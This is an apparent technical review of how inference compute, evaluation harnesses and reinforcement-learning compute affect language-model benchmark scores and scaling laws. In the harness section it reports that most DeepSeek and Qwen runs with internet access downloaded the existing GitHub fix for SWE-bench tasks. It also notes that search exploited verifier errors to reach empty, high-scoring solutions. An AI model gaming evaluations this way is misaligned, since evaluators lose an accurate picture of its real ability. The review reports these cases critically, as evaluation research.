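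Extra inference compute can't make up for less pretraining when a model lacks the knowledge that a problem requires. If p, the success rate per attempt, is zero, pass@k is zero for any k. All the Pythia models failed every CodeContests problem even with 10,000 attempts, and Brown and colleagues suspect that their training data contained too little code. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on the same benchmark with repeated attempts. A tiny success rate can therefore lead to much higher scores than a rate of zero, though detecting the difference may take thousands of samples.

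A model that makes many attempts at a problem may produce the right answer, but without a reliable verifier there may be no way to pick it out. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 attempts per MATH problem, its coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose by more than 15 percentage points. But choosing the final answer by voting or with a reward model, a network trained to score answers, raised accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best.

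Even a good verifier's errors limit how much generating more answers can help. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are correct, and a verifier accepts all of those but also 1% of the wrong ones. About half the accepted answers will be wrong, and generating more won't change that proportion. Search can make the problem worse by finding answers that the verifier wrongly scores highly. In the PaLM 2 experiments, guided search reduced accuracy on easy problems as the budget grew, and some of the highest-scoring solutions contained repetitive, empty steps or were far too short.

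Tests for code have errors too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same solution. On CodeContests, the tests rejected some supposedly correct solutions for 35 of 122 problems.

Voting works poorly when a model often repeats the same error. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, 50 samples will almost certainly include the right answer, but the wrong one will usually win the vote, and more samples make that outcome more certain. Revision can also introduce errors. The fine-tuned PaLM 2 model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones when it revised them without a way to keep the best version.

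Better ways to check answers would let inference replace training on more tasks. Brown and colleagues suggest translating informal mathematics into Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. For creative writing, which has no single right answer, they expect that someone would first have to find a way to compare samples.

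## How released models' scores change with the token budget

Most experiments on replacing training with inference used small or older models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave leading commercial models far more tokens than evaluators normally allow and measured how much their scores rose. The study comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

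### Six models with up to 30 million tokens

The main experiment covered three generations from each of two developers, released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They worked on up to 100 tasks each from FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro (long software engineering tasks) and HealthBench Hard (medical conversations, which an AI grader scores against doctors' criteria). All of them ran in the same harness, which gave them more room in three ways:

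- It allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark.
- When the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part and carried on from the summary.
- The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, although the harness stopped it if it kept submitting the same one.

Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five, the harness returned whether each submission was correct, and in the other five it only confirmed that the answer was saved. The budgets count input as well as output, and an agent rereads its earlier work at every step, so these totals are much larger than the output token counts given for other studies.

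McFadyen and colleagues then compared the score at their own cap with the score at the budget evaluators usually allow. Evaluators limit time or turns rather than tokens on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, so the usual token budget for those two is an estimate, and the table uses its upper end. The last column gives the average gain in score per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
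|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench's gain is small only because its usual budget is already close to the cap. Its scores rose almost as much per tenfold increase in tokens as scores on FrontierMath did, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, a budget 625 times the usual one made almost no difference to scores.

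The spreads for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are nearly as large as the gains, so some models benefited much more than others. With only 12 FrontierMath tasks, each is worth 8.3 points, and the average gain is less than one and a half tasks. These tasks are also public, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

### Why a fixed budget can understate newer models

McFadyen and colleagues divided progress between generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two separate attempts. Efficiency is how few output tokens it needs for a task it can solve, and reliability is how often it succeeds on such tasks. The next table shows the change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty, estimated from their regression results. It includes 71 cybersecurity challenges from earlier AISI tests, which covered ten models.

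| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Output tokens per solved task | Reliability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | −32% (not significant) | +61 |
| Cybersecurity challenges | +49 | −75% | +22 |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 | −33% | +15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +7% (not significant) | +22 |
| HealthBench | +10 | −49% | +1 (not significant) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | −19% | +10 |

Reach improved on every benchmark and reliability on almost every one, but token savings were uneven. The savings are hard to measure because newer models solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens. Among tasks that every model could solve, newer models used fewer tokens on four of the benchmarks. FrontierMath had only four such tasks, too few for an estimate.

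On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving at larger token budgets. An evaluation that stops at 1 million tokens therefore captures most of what the older models can do but less of what the newer ones can do, so it understates the gap between generations.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds a reason for this. In cybersecurity and software engineering, a task that takes a skilled person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

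The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity task that each model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, this rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. Across models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The tests cover only cybersecurity, where a program can confirm success. AISI also notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of individual tasks.

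### What a user would get

The study counts an attempt as successful if any of its submissions is correct, even when the model received no feedback showing which one was correct. A user without the answer key would have to choose among the submissions.

The difference is largest on Humanity's Last Exam. The models' first submissions were right about 24% of the time. Counting a question as correct if any submission was right raises this to about 33% without feedback and about 50% with it. Feedback lets a model rule out wrong answers and keep trying, and it took 12 or 13 submissions to get most of the gain. Such feedback is realistic for code that comes with tests, but much less so for an expert question nobody has answered yet.

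Without feedback, the larger budget added 8.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam. The models had no tools on this benchmark and could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per reply, so a first answer would rarely have needed more than the usual 64,000 tokens. Nearly all of the gain must therefore come from later submissions, and a user who takes the first answer would get almost none of it.

On FrontierMath, by contrast, later submissions contributed at most 5.3 of the 11.4 points that the larger budget added without feedback. At least 6 points therefore came from first answers that took more than a million tokens, and a user would get those points too. However, 6 points is less than one of the 12 tasks is worth.

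When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. Scores did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept their correct solutions. In a small pilot, a language model that picked among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

They also divided the same total budget among ten independent attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This raised the score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but by only 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. The 78% on HealthBench is probably too high, because taking the best of ten scores favours those the grader set too high. The grader's scores often differed from those of stronger graders by 0.2 or more, on a scale where 0.38 counted as a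 pass. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out because they go in both directions, but that holds for an average, not for the best of ten scores.

Newer models gained less from separate attempts, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with a single long one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found the opposite on open-ended tasks, where agents improved quickly at first but eventually fell behind independent sampling.

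### Where more tokens stop helping

Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, looked for the point at which extra inference compute adds little accuracy. They ran 19 open models on five mathematics and science benchmarks, estimated the compute per answer (including attention) and traced the frontier, the best accuracy for a given amount of compute. Accuracy rose steeply at first, then flattened below 10¹⁶ FLOP per answer on GSM8K and MATH-500 and at higher compute on AIME and GPQA Diamond. Mixture-of-experts models dominated the frontier, and some small models with long chains of thought matched models of over 30 billion parameters with less compute.

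Almost every point on that frontier is a different model, so the bend may partly reflect which models happened to be available. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b gives a cleaner test, because Prucs and colleagues ran it at low, medium and high reasoning effort. It scored 89.6%, 95.6% and 95.4% on MATH-500, so high effort did no better than medium. On the 2025 AIME it scored 43.3%, 56.6% and 80.0%, a gain of 23.4 points from medium to high.

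Much of a larger token budget goes to attempts that still fail. In the same study, 97% of the models used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful one. Models also write more about harder problems, so these results don't show that long reasoning causes mistakes.

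Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) argue in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* that extra tokens can cause mistakes. They tested four open models with limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens and found that 3 to 19% of questions were answered correctly at one limit but incorrectly at a higher one, even after they excluded unfinished answers. But their sampling settings were meant to produce the same text every time, and the limit only cut the text off, so an answer that was complete at 512 tokens should have been identical at 4,096. Unless the prompt mentioned the limit, the changes more likely came from small differences between runs than from the extra tokens.

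A larger model can solve harder problems but doesn't necessarily need fewer tokens. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The four tasks, such as adding a list of numbers, could be made harder by making the input longer. For an input of length n, the chance of a correct answer followed

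p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the accuracy on the shortest inputs and p∞ is the level it falls to on very long ones. A larger ν means a slower decline, so ν measures capability. On addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. If p₀ were 100% and p∞ were zero, the smallest model would add 100 numbers correctly 2% of the time and the largest 76%.

Capability, ν, grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, so doubling the size raised ν by a factor of about 1.6. Correct answers did not get consistently longer or shorter as size increased. At equal length, an answer from the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 47 times as much compute as one from the smallest model. The tasks are artificial and the models come from two families of base model, so the exponent may not apply elsewhere.

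### How much the harness matters

The software that runs a model, called a harness, can change its score even more than the token budget can. The largest recent difference is on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on reasoning effort, in a standard harness, where it keeps only the notes it writes. In a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% and cost less at every effort level.

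Reported differences on software tasks are smaller but still substantial. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It also cites differences on SWE-bench Verified of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Some of this may be chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, note that most such comparisons use a single run, though repeated runs of the same setup can differ by up to 6 points. They ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, repeating many of the runs, and found that no harness was consistently best. On the larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference between harnesses of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

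The exceptions depended on the model. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in a harness called OpenCode than in the other two, apparently because OpenCode didn't let it continue replies that had reached the output limit. On the 45 hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in the simplest harness. Scores differed much more between models. On those 45 tasks, the weakest model scored 22–33% and the strongest scored 80–84%. In early runs that allowed internet access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the existing fix from GitHub, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked access.

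Whether a harness changes the ranking of models depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agree across harnesses. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a web-browsing test, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The 0.15 figure is very uncertain, with an interval from nearly 0 to 0.58.

### Many scores for the same pretraining

A model's pretraining compute is fixed at release, but its score still depends on how much it reasons. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows how large this effect is by giving the scores of OpenAI's two models at each reasoning effort level. The larger model took nine times as much training compute as the smaller one, according to Ruiloba Portilla's figures.

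| Benchmark (% score, no tools on the first three) | 20b, low effort | 20b, high effort | 120b, low effort | 120b, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 37.1 | 91.7 | 50.4 | 92.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.8 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 80.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.2 | 10.9 | 5.2 | 14.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37.4 | 60.7 | 47.9 | 62.4 |
| MMLU | 80.4 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 90.0 |

On AIME, switching the smaller model from low to high effort added 55 points, while using nine times as much training compute added less than 1 point at high effort. On MMLU's general-knowledge questions, raising effort and increasing training compute each added about 4 to 6 points.

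On a chart of scores against pretraining compute, each model's scores would form a vertical column, and the slope between the two models would depend on which scores the analyst picked. For GPQA Diamond, comparing the models at the same effort, low or high, gives a gain of 9 to 11 points per tenfold increase in training compute. Comparing the larger model at low effort with the smaller one at high effort gives −5, and the reverse gives 24. A chart that uses whatever setting each developer chose to publish can therefore make pretraining look harmful or more than twice as useful as it is.

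The newest models' scores vary by a similar amount. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 43 at low effort and 57 at maximum on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. With a very small token budget, a smaller model can even outscore a larger one. In Guedes de Souza and Panisson's tests on GPQA Diamond, Llama-3 8B beat Llama-3.3 70B by 21% to 14% with a limit of 512 tokens, but the larger model led clearly at 1,024. Both scores at 512 tokens are worse than guessing because unfinished answers count as wrong.

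These vertical spreads also depend on pretraining. In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of the gpt-oss models, the larger model gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, while the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer service agents. Correcting every model's score for reasoning effort by the same amount would therefore leave some of the spread.

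## Experiments that vary pretraining and reinforcement learning compute together

Two releases of one pretrained model can score differently at the same token budget because one had more reinforcement learning (RL). If pretraining compute predicted scores well again once RL compute was known, the old charts would need only one more axis, for RL compute. Testing this takes many training runs, so researchers have mostly done it with small models. The simplest experiments keep the pretrained model fixed and vary only the RL.

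### The curve for reinforcement learning alone

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such runs, a GPU-hour being one chip running for one hour. Most of the runs trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Every 100 steps, they measured its accuracy on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each. Accuracy followed the curve

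score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is RL compute and R₀ is the score before RL. A is the score's ceiling with unlimited RL compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B is the steepness. This is the S-curve from the pretraining charts in another form, with k equal to 2.3 times B.

In a set of 16,000-hour runs, B was about 2 for the best recipe. With B = 2, the model has made 50% of its total gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that compute and 94% at four times. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 9 times as much compute. On the pretraining curve with k = 1.15, which roughly matches the early estimate for o1, the same rise takes about 6,600 times as much. A single RL run therefore makes most of its gain over a much narrower range of compute. This may be partly because more compute in these runs meant more passes through the same problems.

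To test the curve's forecasts, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, then continued the run to 100,000. That is about as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, though on faster chips. The later scores closely followed the prediction. The same was true for a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, when they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 hours and continued the run to 45,000. Such forecasts help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but predicting scores at two or three times the compute is fairly easy once a curve has begun to flatten. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems.

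The ceiling depends on both the model and how developers train it. In one comparison, calculating the network's last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of the same recipe differed by only about 0.02. The change mattered much less for the 8-billion-parameter model once the recipe included other improvements. Raising the limit on answer length in training from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs fell behind in long ones. RL compute therefore predicts a score only for a given recipe.

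It also predicts scores only for the base model it was fitted to. Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's score with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher ceiling. Khatri and colleagues did not fit a law that includes pretraining compute, but they name doing so as the natural next step.

### When a straight line is good enough

The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight, so some researchers use a simpler formula in which every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared this formula with the S-curve in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the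 compute.

Up to step 200, the straight line and the S-curve were often almost indistinguishable, with an average R² above 0.99, but they separated afterwards. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one that also trained on code levelled off and followed the S-curve better. A forecaster could not have predicted from the early fit which curve to expect. Extrapolation worked well on mathematics benchmarks and on the average score, but less well on coding and planning.

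Cheng and colleagues also derived both formulas from a simplified mathematical model of RL, in which the language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Both formulas are accurate to within about 1% as long as the chance of picking a workable strategy changes by no more than about 30 percentage points. The straight line therefore suits short runs in the middle of the curve. Runs long enough to show a bend are better fitted with the S-curve, whose ceiling is mostly a guess before the bend appears.

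How well performance can be predicted from compute also depends on the score used. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax, with no language model or pretraining. The average game score did not extrapolate well. An Elo rating, which compares agents by who does better on the same levels, rose by a steady 241 points with each tenfold increase in compute in one game and 224 in the other. Under the usual Elo formula, an agent with ten times the compute of another should beat it about 80% of the time. Forecasts held at up to 100 times the compute used for the fit. However, at one stage in Craftax, the best model size fell as compute rose, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that such scaling laws exist for every environment.

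### Larger models gain more from the same training

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gave the same RL training to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned 63 models on mathematics and measured L, the share of 500 held-out problems that a model gets wrong. For a model with N parameters,

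log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N), with k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

E(N) sets the starting level, and k(N) sets how fast errors fall with RL compute. K is the highest value k(N) can reach, and N₀ is the model size at which k(N) is half of K. For the base models, one of the fits gives K = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion. The table uses those values and also lists the accuracy each model reached by the end of training.

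| Parameters | k | Fewer errors per tenfold RL compute | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% | 7% |
| 3 billion | 0.025 | 6% | 18% |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% | 34% |
| 14 billion | 0.070 | 15% | 45% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% | 54% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% | 61% |

Using ten times more RL compute barely reduced the smallest model's errors but removed nearly a quarter of the largest model's. Increasing model size helped less above 32 billion parameters. At small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model even outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one, because each training step took less compute and it could complete more of them. Curves fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted the largest model's progress well.

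These gains were mostly in mathematics. Scores on coding and science questions barely changed, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues found that the effect on other subjects also depends on the base model. After training on the same mathematics problems, the scores of Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 moved in opposite directions on many tasks. The amount of RL compute is therefore a poor predictor of scores unless the subject of the training is also known.

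Tan and colleagues cannot say which property of larger models makes them learn faster. If Alibaba trained every size on the same text, pretraining compute rises in proportion to parameters, so the study cannot separate their effects. Doing so would require pretraining models of each size on several amounts of data, then giving all of them reinforcement learning.

### The whole pipeline in chess

Shen and colleagues did this with chess, where models of a few million parameters can already play reasonably well and a program can check every move. They copied the usual stages of language model training:

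1. **Pretraining.** The model learns to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. Each move is four tokens, and the whole vocabulary has 81. The models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters and trained on 200 million to 52 billion tokens.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learns to write a chain of thought before it moves. The examples came from a 200-million-parameter model that proposed several continuations of the game, followed by the best of them.
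3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model tries to solve chess puzzles. It earns a reward of 1 if every move matches the solution and 0 otherwise, and the algorithm compares eight attempts at each puzzle, much as DeepSeek's did.

Because reinforcement learning required so much compute, the researchers ran it on only four model sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters). They started from 8 to 11 different amounts of pretraining for each size, which gave them 36 runs they could use to fit a scaling law. They sorted the test puzzles into five groups by difficulty and fitted the law to the third and fourth, because the stronger models had little left to gain on easier puzzles and the models rarely solved the hardest ones.

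### A joint law for pretraining and reinforcement learning

Few of the runs were long enough to show a ceiling, so Shen and colleagues used the straight-line formula and let its level and slope depend on pretraining:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, and C_RL is RL compute. L is the pretraining loss on human games that the model has not seen, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C_ref is a fixed reference of 10²⁰ FLOP. The second term is zero when C_RL equals C_ref, so f(L) is the score at that point. The function g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

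The fitted curve for f falls steeply as loss rises:

f(L) ≈ 0.031 + 130 × e^(−12.85 × L)

Lowering the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the predicted score after reinforcement learning from 14% to 24%. The slope g, which is the gain per tenfold increase in RL compute, also rises with pretraining, so better-pretrained models start ahead and extend their lead as RL training continues. When Shen and colleagues refitted g four times, leaving out a different model size each time, ten times more pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to this gain, and ten times more parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points.

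Models with lower pretraining loss almost always scored higher. The rank correlation between loss and score, ignoring the sign, was 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL compute and 0.99 at 10²⁰, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The slope is harder to predict than the level, as its correlation with the logarithm of pretraining tokens was 0.84.

Reinforcement learning strengthened the link between pretraining and scores. A curve in pretraining loss explained 70% of the variation in scores between models before reinforcement learning, and 98% at the reference amount of reinforcement learning. This matches what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found when they gave every model the same fine-tuning.

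The law also predicted runs left out of the fit well. Its typical error was 1 percentage point when it used the missing run's measured loss, and 2 points when it used a loss calculated from a formula in N and T, as it would have to for a model that nobody has trained yet. Predicting all the 680-million-parameter runs from smaller models gave a typical error of 4.8 points, so the law is noticeably less accurate for models larger than any in the fit.

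Only the 20-million-parameter runs were long enough to estimate the ceiling A from the S-curve. Across the ten runs, A ranged from 12% to 47% on a broader set of puzzles, and pretraining loss explained 90% of that variation. At least in chess, then, the limit that Khatri and colleagues measured for a fixed base model depends on how well that model was pretrained.

### How to divide a budget between the two stages

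For a given compute budget, more pretraining improves the starting point for reinforcement learning (RL) but leaves less compute for it. Shen and colleagues looked for the highest-scoring split at each total budget. With small budgets, nearly all the compute should go into pretraining, because RL achieves little from a weak start. As the budget grew, the best RL share for the 20-million-parameter model rose from 5% to 32%.

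They then used the fitted law to compare model sizes. The best RL share rose from about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model first came out ahead to about 28% at the corresponding budget for the 680-million-parameter model. Scores were nearly the same over a range of shares around the best one, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. Adding RL did not noticeably change the best ratio of pretraining tokens to parameters, although repeated sampling did in the experiments of Roberts and colleagues.

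The best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning also depends on how the models are scored. When a puzzle counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, reinforcement learning hardly helped the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse. With this scoring, more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

### From chess to mathematics

To see whether the pattern extends to text, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages. They gave 14 versions of the model, saved between 10 and 200 billion tokens, the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Versions with a lower pretraining loss again scored higher after reinforcement learning. The gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute rose almost linearly with the logarithm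 of pretraining tokens.

This supports the chess result but is a weaker test, because all 14 versions have the same number of parameters. Tokens, compute and loss therefore change together, and any of the three would predict the outcome. The experiment can't show whether two models with equal pretraining compute but different sizes would respond equally well to reinforcement learning.

Some features of chess probably make it more predictable than language. Every puzzle has exactly one right solution, and a model needs no knowledge of the world. Doubling the tokens also cuts the data-dependent part of the loss by 38% in the chess fit, compared with 18% under the usual estimate for text, so an extra token may help a chess model more than a language model.

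The largest pretraining budget in the main sweep was also tiny, at 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 1/50,000 of DeepSeek-V3's. A mistake in how the fine-tuning handled long inputs held back the models, especially the small ones, so the results may exaggerate the advantage of size. The RL shares of 20 to 32% apply to these chess models and are not a sound basis for planning a laboratory's training run.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

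Pretraining would matter even more if reinforcement learning could only bring out what a base model can already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current methods are limited in this way. They gave base models, and versions of them trained with reinforcement learning, many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then moved ahead on every mathematics benchmark tested. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

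Accuracy can rise while the range of solvable problems shrinks. Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the success rate on A to 90% but lowers it on B to zero. Average accuracy rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

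Correct answers can be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. Most of the base models' successes were therefore not luck, although these samples are small. Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's answers, unlike reinforcement learning, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

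Other researchers disagreed. According to Cheng and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that longer reinforcement learning widened the range of problems models could solve, and Wen and colleagues showed that grading the reasoning instead of the final answer can change the comparison. Shen and colleagues cite Yuan and colleagues, who argued that reinforcement learning combines skills from pretraining into new ones, and Sun and colleagues, who saw sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

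The answer seems to vary with the task. Cheng and colleagues gave models up to 1,024 attempts and usually saw the pattern that Yue and colleagues describe, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solves, training on mathematics raised Qwen3's score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. On a set of competitive programming problems, training on mathematics alone and training on mathematics plus code changed the score at 1,024 attempts in opposite directions.

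Their explanation is that scores at N attempts depend mainly on problems that a model solves about once in N tries. Those scores rise if reinforcement learning makes a rare but valid strategy more common, and fall if it suppresses that strategy. In either case, the model may be using only strategies that the base model already had.

Cheng and colleagues looked for new strategies by comparing the base and trained models on 240 questions, with 16 answers per question from each model. The trained model used an average of 2.7 strategies per question, fewer than the base model's 3.2, but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers. This is weak evidence of a new ability, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

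In chess, researchers can study the effect of reinforcement learning more closely because they can calculate the model's probability for every legal move. If reinforcement learning only sharpened these probabilities, it would raise them all to the same power and rescale them to total 100%. With a power of 2, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would become 78%, 20% and 2%. The moves would stay in the same order. Shen and colleagues found that this rule describes the average change only moderately well and that the effect differs a lot between positions.

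On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. It also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already favoured, which helps explain why scores with 16 attempts barely improved.

The moves that reinforcement learning made more likely can support either the view that it adds abilities or the view that it only amplifies existing ones. A move with a probability of 4% is not new, since the earlier model would play it about once in 25 attempts. But that model would solve a puzzle that needs three such moves in a row only about once in 15,600 attempts, so it would usually fail even with a thousand tries. For long tasks, making rare steps common has much the same practical effect as adding an ability. The base model must still take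 each step occasionally, which depends on pretraining.

### Models with the same pretraining compute

The performance of chess models closely follows their pretraining loss, but compute alone doesn't determine that loss, because models with equal compute can differ in size and in the amount and kind of data. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 language models from scratch to study these choices. They trained the models first on general educational web pages, then on another 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy on school and competition mathematics. The compute figures are the usual estimate and cover both rounds of pretraining.

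| Parameters | General tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 0.8 × 10²¹ | 12.1% | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 12.8% | 17.5% |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 14.1% | 20.1% |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 5.0 × 10²¹ | 22.0% | 27.8% |

The 4-billion-parameter model trained on 80 billion general tokens had 40% more pretraining compute than the smaller model trained on 320 billion, but scored 4 points lower after reinforcement learning. Doubling the larger model's general data to 160 billion tokens added 12 points. That jump is suspiciously large, and a bigger model would normally learn at least as much from the same text as a smaller one. The training settings may have been a poor fit for the 80-billion-token run, so the size of the reversal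 is less certain than the general point that equal compute can give unequal results.

General pretraining had diminishing returns for the smaller model. Nearly tripling pretraining compute raised its score after reinforcement learning by only about 2 points. Qi and colleagues found that gains saturated at 80 to 160 tokens per parameter and that some scores on other subjects fell with further pretraining. Shen and colleagues report no such plateau for their 1-billion-parameter mathematics model, which they pretrained on up to 200 tokens per parameter. The difference may be due to the pretraining data, which was mostly mathematical in Shen and colleagues' study.

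In EvoLM, the mathematics stage added less than a third to the pretraining compute of the model with 160 billion general tokens and raised its accuracy on a cleaned-up version of GSM8K from 6% to 21%, before any reinforcement learning. The gain from reinforcement learning tended to grow with the amount of mathematical text. Without any such text, reinforcement learning left some scores lower than fine-tuning alone. More general text had little effect on the gain from reinforcement learning, which stayed between 4 and 6 points in every row of the table.

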